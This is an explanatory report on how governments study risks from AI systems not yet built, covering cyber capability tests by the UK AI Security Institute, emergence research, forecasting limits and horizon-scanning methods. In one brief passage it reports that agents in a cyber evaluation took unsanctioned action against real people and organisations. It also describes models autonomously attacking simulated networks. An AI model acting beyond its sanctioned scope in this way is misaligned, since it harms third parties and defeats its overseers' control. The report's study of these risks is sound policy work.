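# Continuous foresight on the risks of advanced AI: how governments can study systems not yet built

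## What foresight on advanced AI is and how it entered government

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to improve current decisions. Foresight on advanced AI is the study of what AI systems more capable than any that exist might be able to do, what harm could follow, and which preparations are worth funding before those systems arrive. Government science offices, cyber security agencies, testing institutes and international organisations all do this work, most of them only since 2023. They advise ministers, who do not have to follow the advice.

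Governments want the advice because a ministry needs months or years to write a rule, which it then wants to last, and the systems it can examine go out of date in the meantime. The tests go out of date too. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most capable models. AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had expected that test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

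### One question, several ways to study it

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. When the UK's Government Office for Science used a similar definition in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* in October 2023, the term referred to models of the GPT-4 generation. It now refers to quite different systems, so readers can't check a claim about "frontier AI" without knowing its date.

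*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It differs from capability, though people often confuse the two. A model that can break into a computer network has a dangerous capability, but the risk also depends on who can get hold of the model, whether its safeguards hold, and how well hospitals and power companies look after their own systems. The Office similarly said that a novel risk materialises only if the strategies for managing the new capability also fail.

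The other basic terms name ways of studying a risk. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same question, in this case whether an AI agent could run a damaging cyberattack alone. An AI agent is a system that takes a long series of actions towards a goal without a human at each step.

*Horizon scanning* is the systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that policy does not yet cover. In 2023 it could have raised the question of whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, but not answered it. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for that autumn's AI Safety Summit, describes two early signs. Developers had turned language models into agents such as AutoGPT, which split a goal into steps and tried to carry them out with tools from the internet. Members of underground hacking forums claimed that ChatGPT was helping them recreate malware in other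 programming languages. Neither sign showed that an agent could carry out an attack, and AutoGPT kept getting stuck in loops.

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one plausible future, with no probability attached. Its writer assumes that a development happens and works out what would follow. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, open-source developers produce highly autonomous agents, and AI-based attacks on infrastructure and public services become far more frequent and severe. Officials can use this scenario to check whether their current plans would cope. The Office wrote that "scenarios are not predictions", so this one can serve its purpose even if it gets a date wrong.

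A *forecast* is a probability or estimate for a stated outcome by a stated date, which somebody can score afterwards. For example, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled humans to stay involved. "Unlikely" here stands for a specific range of probabilities on a scale that British intelligence analysts share.

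*Monitoring* is the repeated observation of what is already happening, in tests and in the real world. Tests now provide fairly strong evidence that AI models can break into computer networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models broke into a network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

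Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. On 3 November 2026 the head of NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of the flaws that AI was uncovering, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If the two statements concern the same attacks, the rise had been under way for about two months before the agency could see it. These attacks involved people using AI agents against familiar weaknesses, rather than agents acting alone. In a case closer to autonomous attack, AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken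 sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. It is still unknown what an agent could do alone against a well-defended target whose defenders respond to the attack.

### "Long-term" as a distance in capability

The 2023 discussion paper separated the current cyber capabilities of frontier AI from projected ones, which included autonomous attacks. Models at the time could advise an attacker or save a skilled one some time, but they often gave unhelpful answers. About three years later, AISI watched two models take over a hardened simulated network without help. Risks from systems that do not yet exist can therefore be only a few years away.

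The long term is better measured in capability than in years. A risk is long-term when the systems that could cause it are far beyond any that can be tested now, however many years it takes to build them. Calendar dates are a poor measure because experts disagree widely about the speed of progress. When the Government Office for Science asked experts in 2023 when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at or above human level in most cognitive tasks) might first appear, their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. To sort risks by date, a ministry would first have to take a side in that dispute. If it sorts them by capability, it can list what a system would need in order to cause the harm and watch for each item. The Office drew up such a list for more general AI, including better memory, better planning, greater accuracy and more autonomy.

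Capability is still an awkward measure because it has no single scale. OpenAI's GPT models, for instance, acquired language skills before basic mathematics. When a risk depends on several abilities, AI systems can be close to some of them and far from others, and the last missing ability may arrive with little notice.

### One-off studies and continuous foresight

The Office's paper was a one-off study. Its staff gathered evidence between April and September 2023 and reported in October. The published version carries an update date of April 2025, but it still describes what models could do in 2023. That description was reasonable when the Office wrote it, but it is now too outdated to use for planning.

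Continuous foresight repeats the exercise on a fixed schedule. The people doing it keep their old judgments where others can find them, score them once the outcomes are known, and revise their views.

AISI's work on cyber capability shows why repeated measurement is useful. The institute estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. By May, two newer models had substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which described it as unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

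With a doubling time of 8 months, task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year. With the revised doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold. A ministry that had commissioned a single study in November and never updated it would have been preparing for less than half the yearly growth that the same team's figures implied three months later. AISI warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a law, which is another reason to keep updating it.

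NCSC has its own series of forecasts. In January 2024 it judged that the more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. The May 2025 assessment built on that one and looked ahead to 2027, and NCSC's newer *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* carries the projections to 2028. These forecasts are hard to score. "Unlikely to 2027" could mean until the start of that year or until the end. The 2025 assessment defines neither "advanced" nor "fully automated", so it is unclear whether an attack on a simulated network with no defenders counts as advanced, and two fair-minded people could look at the December 2026 test and score the forecast differently. Forecasters who want a score have to settle what would count when they write the forecast. Even a clear miss would prove little, since unlikely things sometimes happen and it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster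 from a bad one.

### How governments took it up

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, held a joint roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI by 2032. It is the first meeting listed in the OECD's *AI Futures*. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures first met on 13 July 2023, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The group's work informs a project run by the OECD's AI policy staff and its foresight unit, which aims to give governments insight into possible futures of AI and the tools to make policy for them.

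The project led to a report that lists ten items each on future benefits, risks and policy. The risks include sophisticated cyber threats and governments' inability to keep up with the technology. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* summarises the case for foresight by saying that some developments will be difficult or impossible to undo, so governments need to know early where and when to step in. That is a good argument for looking ahead, but the ten risks have no probabilities or dates, so their accuracy will be hard to assess later.

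In Britain the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for its paper, and thanked a long list of contributors that ran from the chief executive of Google DeepMind to officials of the National Crime Agency. The paper was not a statement of policy. Much of it concerns the limits of what a government can know. The companies building the next models may have some idea of what is coming, and people without access to those models have much less. The Office named five further obstacles to monitoring:

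- the pace of development
- secrecy about training data
- disagreement over how to measure progress
- the difficulty of seeing how models work inside
- a shortage of evaluation tools

It also warned that many of the experts who expected artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in the idea.

The Office found too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence from future systems, but reported that many experts thought this very unlikely. It advised working on present harms, which would also be good preparation for some later ones, and thought that focusing on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. This advice has held up well for cyberattacks. The attackers of autumn 2026 exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, only faster and more cheaply.

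The paper was an annex to the discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the discussion paper, the government argued for more research on AI risk. It conceded that some experts thought the risks were overstated, that some researchers doubted anyone could judge how plausible hypothetical future systems were, and that governments had little capacity to check models from outside.

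Governments created AI safety institutes to try to build that capacity. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. The United States set up a counterpart, and in April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access. By the end of that year they had together examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Canada and Australia also have institutes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on common testing practice, according to AISI's updates.

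An institute of this kind can see a model before the public does. The 2023 papers were mostly written without such access. The institute does not make the rules. In Britain, AISI measures how fast cyber capability is growing and works with NCSC, which gives organisations most of the advice on how to respond. NCSC responded to the December 2026 test with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

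## Why the risks of systems not yet built are hard to predict

An institute with early access to a new model can test it, but a ministry planning for later models has to reason from existing ones. This is hard for four reasons. A particular ability can appear suddenly even while average performance follows a steady trend. A dangerous ability doesn't always lead to harm. Nobody has identified all the possible harms. And publishing a forecast changes what people do, which changes the outcome.

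### Steady averages and sudden abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and they call its average error the *loss*. Loss falls steadily as they add computing power and data. But a ministry wants to know whether a model can do a specific task, and specific abilities often do not improve steadily.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of cases. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then jumped. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion.

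Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the computing power and no major change in design. Anyone who had trusted the developers' explanation would have expected the ability to appear only in a new kind of model.

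In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a test gives credit only when all ten steps of an answer are right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole answer succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
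|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole answer rises from 11% to 60%. At 0.50, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a hundred-question test and seem unable to do the task at all. Real errors are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the pattern resembles the jumps in published results.

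To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting the wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Performance then improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the original scoring and asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They argued that some of the claimed cases were not real, but did not deny that models could have emergent abilities.

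Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they pointed out that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. The 2023 reply was that choosing an option also imposes a threshold, and that the curve becomes smooth again if the model gets credit for the probability it puts on the right option.

Later research has not generally supported that. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied such graded scores to two broad exams and still found a turning point once loss fell below a certain level. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason prediction is difficult. On a science exam, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer tracked computing power closely for about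 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, as a multiple-choice test does. To predict the score, even a graded one, a forecaster also has to predict how the model's probabilities shift among the wrong answers.

Smooth improvement may even be the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). Results also depended on details of the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

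Chance also affects which capabilities a model acquires. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and retrained each copy on the same data. The copies split into two groups. One scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because it had failed to learn the answer format, which the other group had learned. A larger model learned it every time. The split remained under graded scoring, so the jump in an individual copy's performance was real, although the probability of a jump can rise gradually with model size. This makes forecasting harder, because developers can't afford to train their largest models dozens of times to see how much the results vary.

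The scoring explanation therefore holds for arithmetic but not in general. Even if it held generally, it would offer limited reassurance, because an attacker usually needs every step to work. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely were not, that would imply about 96% success per step. At 99% per step, the attack would succeed 72% of the time. Testers who score each step separately are more likely to foresee such a rise.

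### From ability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of AI systems' abilities would not show how people will use them. The best evidence for this comes from biology, where AI models do well on written tests and governments worry that the models could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters off. The core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Both groups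 rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer, where access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A forecaster who used results like these to predict success in the laboratory would have overestimated how much the 2025 models could help a novice there.

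The trial is also too imprecise to rely on heavily. So few people finished that the result is compatible with the AI group's success rate being anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, so poor laboratory skills were not the only obstacle. The models have since changed, and a 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. It would take another trial to find out whether better advice leads to more finished experiments. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence anyway,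 because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Safeguards can change the risk of harm even when the underlying model stays the same. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their protections (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version without the external filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of protections refused throughout. A forecaster trying to predict harm from this model would have had to predict OpenAI's decisions about safeguards as well as the model's knowledge of biology.

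How soon a new ability has practical effects also depends on where it is used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that diagnostic systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely. Programmers adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Attackers don't need a regulator's approval, so delays in useful applications are a poor guide to how soon harmful ones will appear.

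### Events missing from the list

So far the harm in question has at least had a name. Often it has none, and this is a deeper problem than a shortage of data. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, distinguish three situations:

- Under *risk*, in the narrow sense used here, analysts know the possible events and can estimate their probabilities. A drug regulator knows that a new medicine may damage the liver. Doctors can recognise the damage, and trials show how often it occurs.
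- Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921, analysts know the events but can't assign probabilities to them. People have described in some detail how a terrorist might use AI to make a nerve agent, but there is no record from which to calculate a rate.
- Under *radical uncertainty*, a term that Carpenter and colleagues take from John Kay and Mervyn King, analysts can't even list all the relevant events.

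Events that nobody imagined can be identified only afterwards. One possible example is the AISI cyber evaluation in which AI agents acted against real people. A list of threats based on past cyberattacks would have included criminals and hostile states, but probably not a government's own safety test.

Drug regulators also started without a complete list of side effects. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems used to count them. The field of frontier AI has had a few years to develop its own, and the properties of its systems change with each generation. Carpenter and colleagues call it impossible to anticipate every path to extreme harm, which earlier researchers had called difficult.

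Analysts often use history to estimate the risks of systems not yet built. This leads to what Nassim Taleb has called the *Lucretius problem*, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. It is named after the Roman poet, who remarked that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. Suppose the severity of each year's worst accident is drawn independently from a distribution that never changes. After 20 years of records, there is an even chance that the next 20 years will bring a worse accident than any in the first 20, because the worst accident of the 40 years is equally likely to fall in either half. If the technology grows more powerful in the meantime, the chance is higher.

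Governments can prepare even under radical uncertainty, because many unforeseen causes lead to the same few consequences, such as a power cut or a hospital without its records. A government can plan for these without knowing the cause. It can also reduce the number of unimagined events by paying people to imagine them, a process that Carpenter and colleagues model mathematically. But it should not add up the probabilities of the harms it has identified and treat the sum as the total risk, because that leaves out the harms nobody has imagined.

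### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts. Investors, engineers and officials determine what happens, and if they believe the forecast, their decisions can make it come true or fail.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress can help to fulfil themselves by attracting money and talent. The standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, describes how the American chip industry used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Companies knew that they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling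 prophecy". Forecasters and AI companies also move in the same social circles, so when several of them agree, they may be repeating the same error.

Warnings tend to make the harm they predict less likely, because people act on them. In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues report that they released the models with additional safeguards. If no attack follows, that alone won't show whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never real.

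In some cases no published probability can be accurate. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance if hospitals don't prepare and a 5% chance if they do, and that they prepare only when the official forecast is at least 10%. A forecast of 10% or more would lead them to prepare, making the true chance 5%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 20%. The government can avoid this problem by publishing two forecasts, one for each course of action. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind for a related reason: an official cannot tell from a single probability whether a particular policy would change it. But only one of the two conditions ever occurs, so nobody can score the other forecast.

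### Does evidence from present systems carry over?

Sceptics sometimes go further and argue that tests on present systems say nothing about future ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. The future systems that matter will have abilities that present systems lack.
2. Nobody can predict an ability by studying systems that lack it.
3. The harm will come from those new abilities.
4. So evidence from present systems says nothing about the harm.

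Whether a system appears to lack an ability depends partly on the test. The small GPT-3 models seemed unable to do certain sums until researchers asked enough questions to detect their rare successes. Some abilities that seem new therefore exist earlier in a weak form, but others don't. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the copies that never learned the answer format showed no trace of it in their scores.

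The weakest step is the claim that nobody can predict an ability from systems that lack it. Wei and colleagues held only that simple extrapolation fails, so better methods might work. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. He recorded when each model formed an internal component that comes before the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Models that formed the component earlier also gained the ability earlier, in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the component typically appeared about 15% of the training run before the ability. However, in an artificial language designed to fool the method, the component gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability was blocked, and Howe needed a stricter rule that combined it with other evidence. The method also requires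 a known internal mechanism, so it would be hard to apply to an ability as broad as running a cyberattack.

Harm also depends on factors besides a system's abilities, such as a target's defences, and governments can already study these. A hospital with unpatched computers, for example, is exposed to both present and future attackers.

So the conclusion is too strong, but it is a useful warning about negative results. If a model can do a dangerous task, its successors probably can too, although performance on some tasks does get worse with scale. But the next release may also succeed where the current model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed on AISI's hardest network, and OpenAI's later models did not. Officials should therefore date reassuring results and repeat the tests.

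How quickly such results go out of date depends on the pace of AI progress, which is disputed. On one view that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI will speed up AI research slightly before it does so dramatically, and companies will release each advance, so weaker systems will give warning of stronger ones. On the opposing view, the acceleration could happen inside a laboratory before the public sees any of it. Tests on released models would then cover systems that the developer had already surpassed.

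### What is more predictable and what is less

Forecasts are most reliable for what goes into AI systems and least reliable for what comes out of them into the world.

| What a government might forecast | How predictable | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | More | Depends on continued investment |
| Investment in the next few years | More | Investors can change their minds |
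| Average performance across many tasks | Fairly | The trend may break beyond past experience |
| When a particular ability will appear | Less | Thresholds, chance and changes in training |
| When human-level AI will arrive | Little | No track record, disputed definitions |
| Harm and economic effects | Little | Depend on users, safeguards and the response |

The order broadly follows Sarma and colleagues, who rate computing power and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling trends as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. Their ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not exactly how accurate a forecast will be. For example, the spending companies have already committed is easy to see, but Bengio and colleagues count continued investment among the major unknowns. At current growth rates, the largest training runs of 2030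 would use about 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power. They estimate that chip production could support up to 100,000 times, if investment continues.

Average performance is easier to predict than single abilities because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out. But even this trend holds best when developers keep the method fixed, and in practice they change it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar computing power can differ widely because of the further training developers give them after the main phase. A correct forecast of performance also does not show how much users will value a model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling trend implied, but the company discontinued it.

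## Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is the usual way to look for risks missing from a government's list. Analysts work with *weak signals*, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change whose importance is not yet clear. AutoGPT was a weak signal in 2023, when a reasonable observer could have seen it as either the first of the autonomous agents or a toy.

A weak signal may also turn out to be noise, such as a random fluctuation in the data, or a blip, which is real but short-lived. Nobody knows which it is until the trend has appeared or failed to appear, as Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*.

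### A scan from start to finish

A group coordinated from Cambridge has scanned for new threats and opportunities in conservation every year since 2009. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the seventeenth round in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. It went as follows:

1. The organisers set the scope. They wanted issues that were new or little known and might affect conservation in the next 5 to 10 years.
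2. The panel's 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues.
3. The organisers removed six issues about current funding cuts, which were already happening, and merged duplicates. That left 88.
4. Each expert privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers sent out the list in three different orders, so that tired experts would not all reach the same issues last.
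5. The organisers set aside issues that more than 55% of the experts had heard of, unless someone made a case for keeping one, and took 35 to a workshop. Each expert had studied four or five that somebody else had submitted.
6. The experts discussed each issue and scored it again. The 15 with the best median ranks made the final list.
7. The team published the list in December 2025. It includes the plastic cables that military drones leave behind and the effect of weight-loss drugs on demand for farmland.
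8. Ten years after each scan, the team looks back at what became of its issues.

The results of a horizon scan depend heavily on early steps such as choosing time horizons and wording the issues. *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*, a paper for the European Food Safety Authority, recommends using several time horizons, because a single one would miss issues that become important earlier or later than expected. According to *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, the report of a 2017 scan, broadly worded issues usually score higher than specific ones because they contain many smaller issues. In an AI scan, "people lose control of AI" would probably score higher than "agents hide copies of their passwords", although the second would be more useful to an official.

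Scans are hard to compare because the field has no standard for reporting how a team found, selected and ranked its issues, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes.

### The Delphi method

The repeated scoring comes from the *Delphi method*, a way of collecting a group's judgments without letting its most senior or talkative members decide the result. Experts first answer alone and anonymously. The organiser then shows them the group's answers, often with reasons, and they answer again, sometimes for several rounds. The result is a summary of their answers, such as the median.

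For *Freshwater mussel conservation*, 17 people wrote 56 short proposals. The organisers removed the names, shuffled the proposals and asked everyone to rank them. They sent round the average ranks before the group met, so each participant could see where the others disagreed.

The private first round records what people thought before they heard their colleagues. Someone who knows a relevant fact can then change minds during the discussion, and because the second scores are also private, nobody has to back down in public. Most scans use a modified Delphi in which the experts meet between rounds, which improves the discussion but brings back some of the social pressure. In either version, the result shows what the group thinks after exchanging reasons, and a group whose members have all read the same papers can agree on something that is wrong.

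### The record in other fields

The first conservation scan, in 2009, listed 15 issues. Its organisers reviewed them a decade later in *Ten Years On* and found that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a low effect, and three had not emerged. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues credit the conservation scans with spotting microplastics and synthetic meat about six years before the public noticed them.

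This is a good record, but the organisers were assessing their own work. They also reviewed only the issues on the list, so the review cannot show how many important issues they missed.

Vague issues are easy to count as successes. The 2016 conservation scan listed artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues now say the issue has developed rapidly. Their evidence is that conservationists use AI to identify species and process sound recordings, which is far from superintelligence.

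The same scan warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. The scan may have helped, or governments might have acted anyway, and Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the purpose of scanning as preparedness, not accuracy. That aim is sensible, but it makes failure hard to detect. A ministry that pays for a scan should at least record which decisions the scan changed. Kemp and colleagues do give one case of influence, in which scans of Antarctic science have directed funding and policy.

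In bioengineering, a 2017 panel of 27 experts cut 70 issues to 20, including the use of adaptable "platform" technologies against new pandemics. Three years later, many candidate COVID-19 vaccines came from platforms built for other diseases. In the 2020 scan, 38 experts cut 83 issues to 41 for discussion and then to 20. Kemp and colleagues describe progress on several of the 2017 issues but do not review them all, so there is no success rate to compare with the conservation scans.

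Health agencies scan for outbreaks every day. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) screens over 2 million pieces of information a year. In 2024 it detected 1,418 potential signals and recorded 150 events in the Americas, according to PAHO's *Epidemic intelligence*. Of those events, 92 proved to be real and acute. In a testimonial on WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*, an official at the World Organisation for Animal Health credits a similar system with roughly 10 to 15% of official reports of exceptional animal health events.

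Much outbreak scanning is, strictly speaking, near-term monitoring rather than horizon scanning. According to *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of research on invasive species, scientists often confuse the two. But outbreak scanning produces thousands of cases whose outcomes are soon known, so it is the best place to study false alarms.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a team collects 1,000 signals about AI, of which 10 matter. The team correctly flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990.

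| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alerts, about 7%, are true. The team is fairly accurate, but important signals are so rare that its false alarms from the other 990 signals far outnumber its correct alerts. The assumption that 1% of signals matter is realistic. Between 2018 and 2022, the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean region detected about 30,000 signals, and 234 of them (0.8%) turned out to be public health events, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service.

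In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated predictions about new health technologies by Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if they were results from a medical test. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that went on to have an impact and correctly dismissed 73% of the others, but only 14% of the technologies it flagged went on to have an impact.

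Its dismissals were right 98% of the time, but dismissing every technology would have been right about 94% of the time, since the figures imply that only about 6% of them mattered. The sample contained few important technologies, so the true detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 36% to 92%.

A second check removes most of the false alerts but also discards some true ones. If another team reviewed the 107 alerts with the same accuracy, and its errors were independent of the first team's, about 6 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain. Together, the two teams would have missed almost 4 of the 10 important signals. It therefore makes sense to follow an alert with a step that takes little effort, such as a search for further evidence. In the Eastern Mediterranean, fewer than 700 of the 30,000 signals needed further verification, and about a third of those were real events.

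### Where to look for signals about AI

Horizon scans in other fields draw on many kinds of sources. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts asked colleagues inside and outside their field and searched social media, podcasts, news, official reports and scientific papers. A team scanning for AI risks needs some more specialised sources, such as the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards.

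| Source | What it may show early | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New methods and unexpected abilities | Results that companies keep secret |
| System cards | Strange or dangerous behaviour in tests | Tests that the developer did not run or report |
| Developer forums | New ways to combine models with tools | Private projects, and proof that the claims are true |
| Misuse reports | Techniques that attackers are trying | Misuse that nobody detected |
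| Internal use at laboratories | What unreleased models do in real work | Nearly everything, unless the company shares it |

The last row shows the most serious gap. A team that reads only public sources will find nothing unusual while a company's unreleased models become more capable than its public ones, and officials may take the lack of findings as good news. Testing institutes with early access to models can fill part of the gap, and so can individuals. Miles and colleagues point out that the earliest reports of COVID-19 came from doctors in Wuhan while the authorities were not acknowledging the problem. The equivalent for AI might be an engineer who notices that a model has started to behave oddly, and a scanning team needs a confidential way to hear from that person.

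Signals about AI also go out of date faster than those about conservation. The conservation team published its list about three months after its workshop. In that time, at AISI's revised doubling time, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by more than half. An annual scan is too slow for AI. A government could instead collect signals continuously, convene experts every few months, and use the results to choose subjects for scenarios or decide what to look for in incident databases.

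### What AI tools add

In 2018 the scanning team at what is now the UK Health Security Agency spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. Miles and colleagues report that the agency now uses language models to scan news reports, remove duplicates and extract the disease, place and date from each. The reports come from a database that covers more than 100 languages.

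AI tools help most with this kind of reading. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) used an AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources to find more than 8,000 research gaps. An expert panel then reduced these to 127 questions.

But collecting more signals can increase the number of false alarms. If the tool in the earlier example collected 10,000 signals instead of 1,000, and the extra 9,000 contained nothing important, the same error rates would produce 1,007 alerts, and still only 8 would be true. A tool that collects more signals also has to filter them better, or experts will get more false alarms than they can check.

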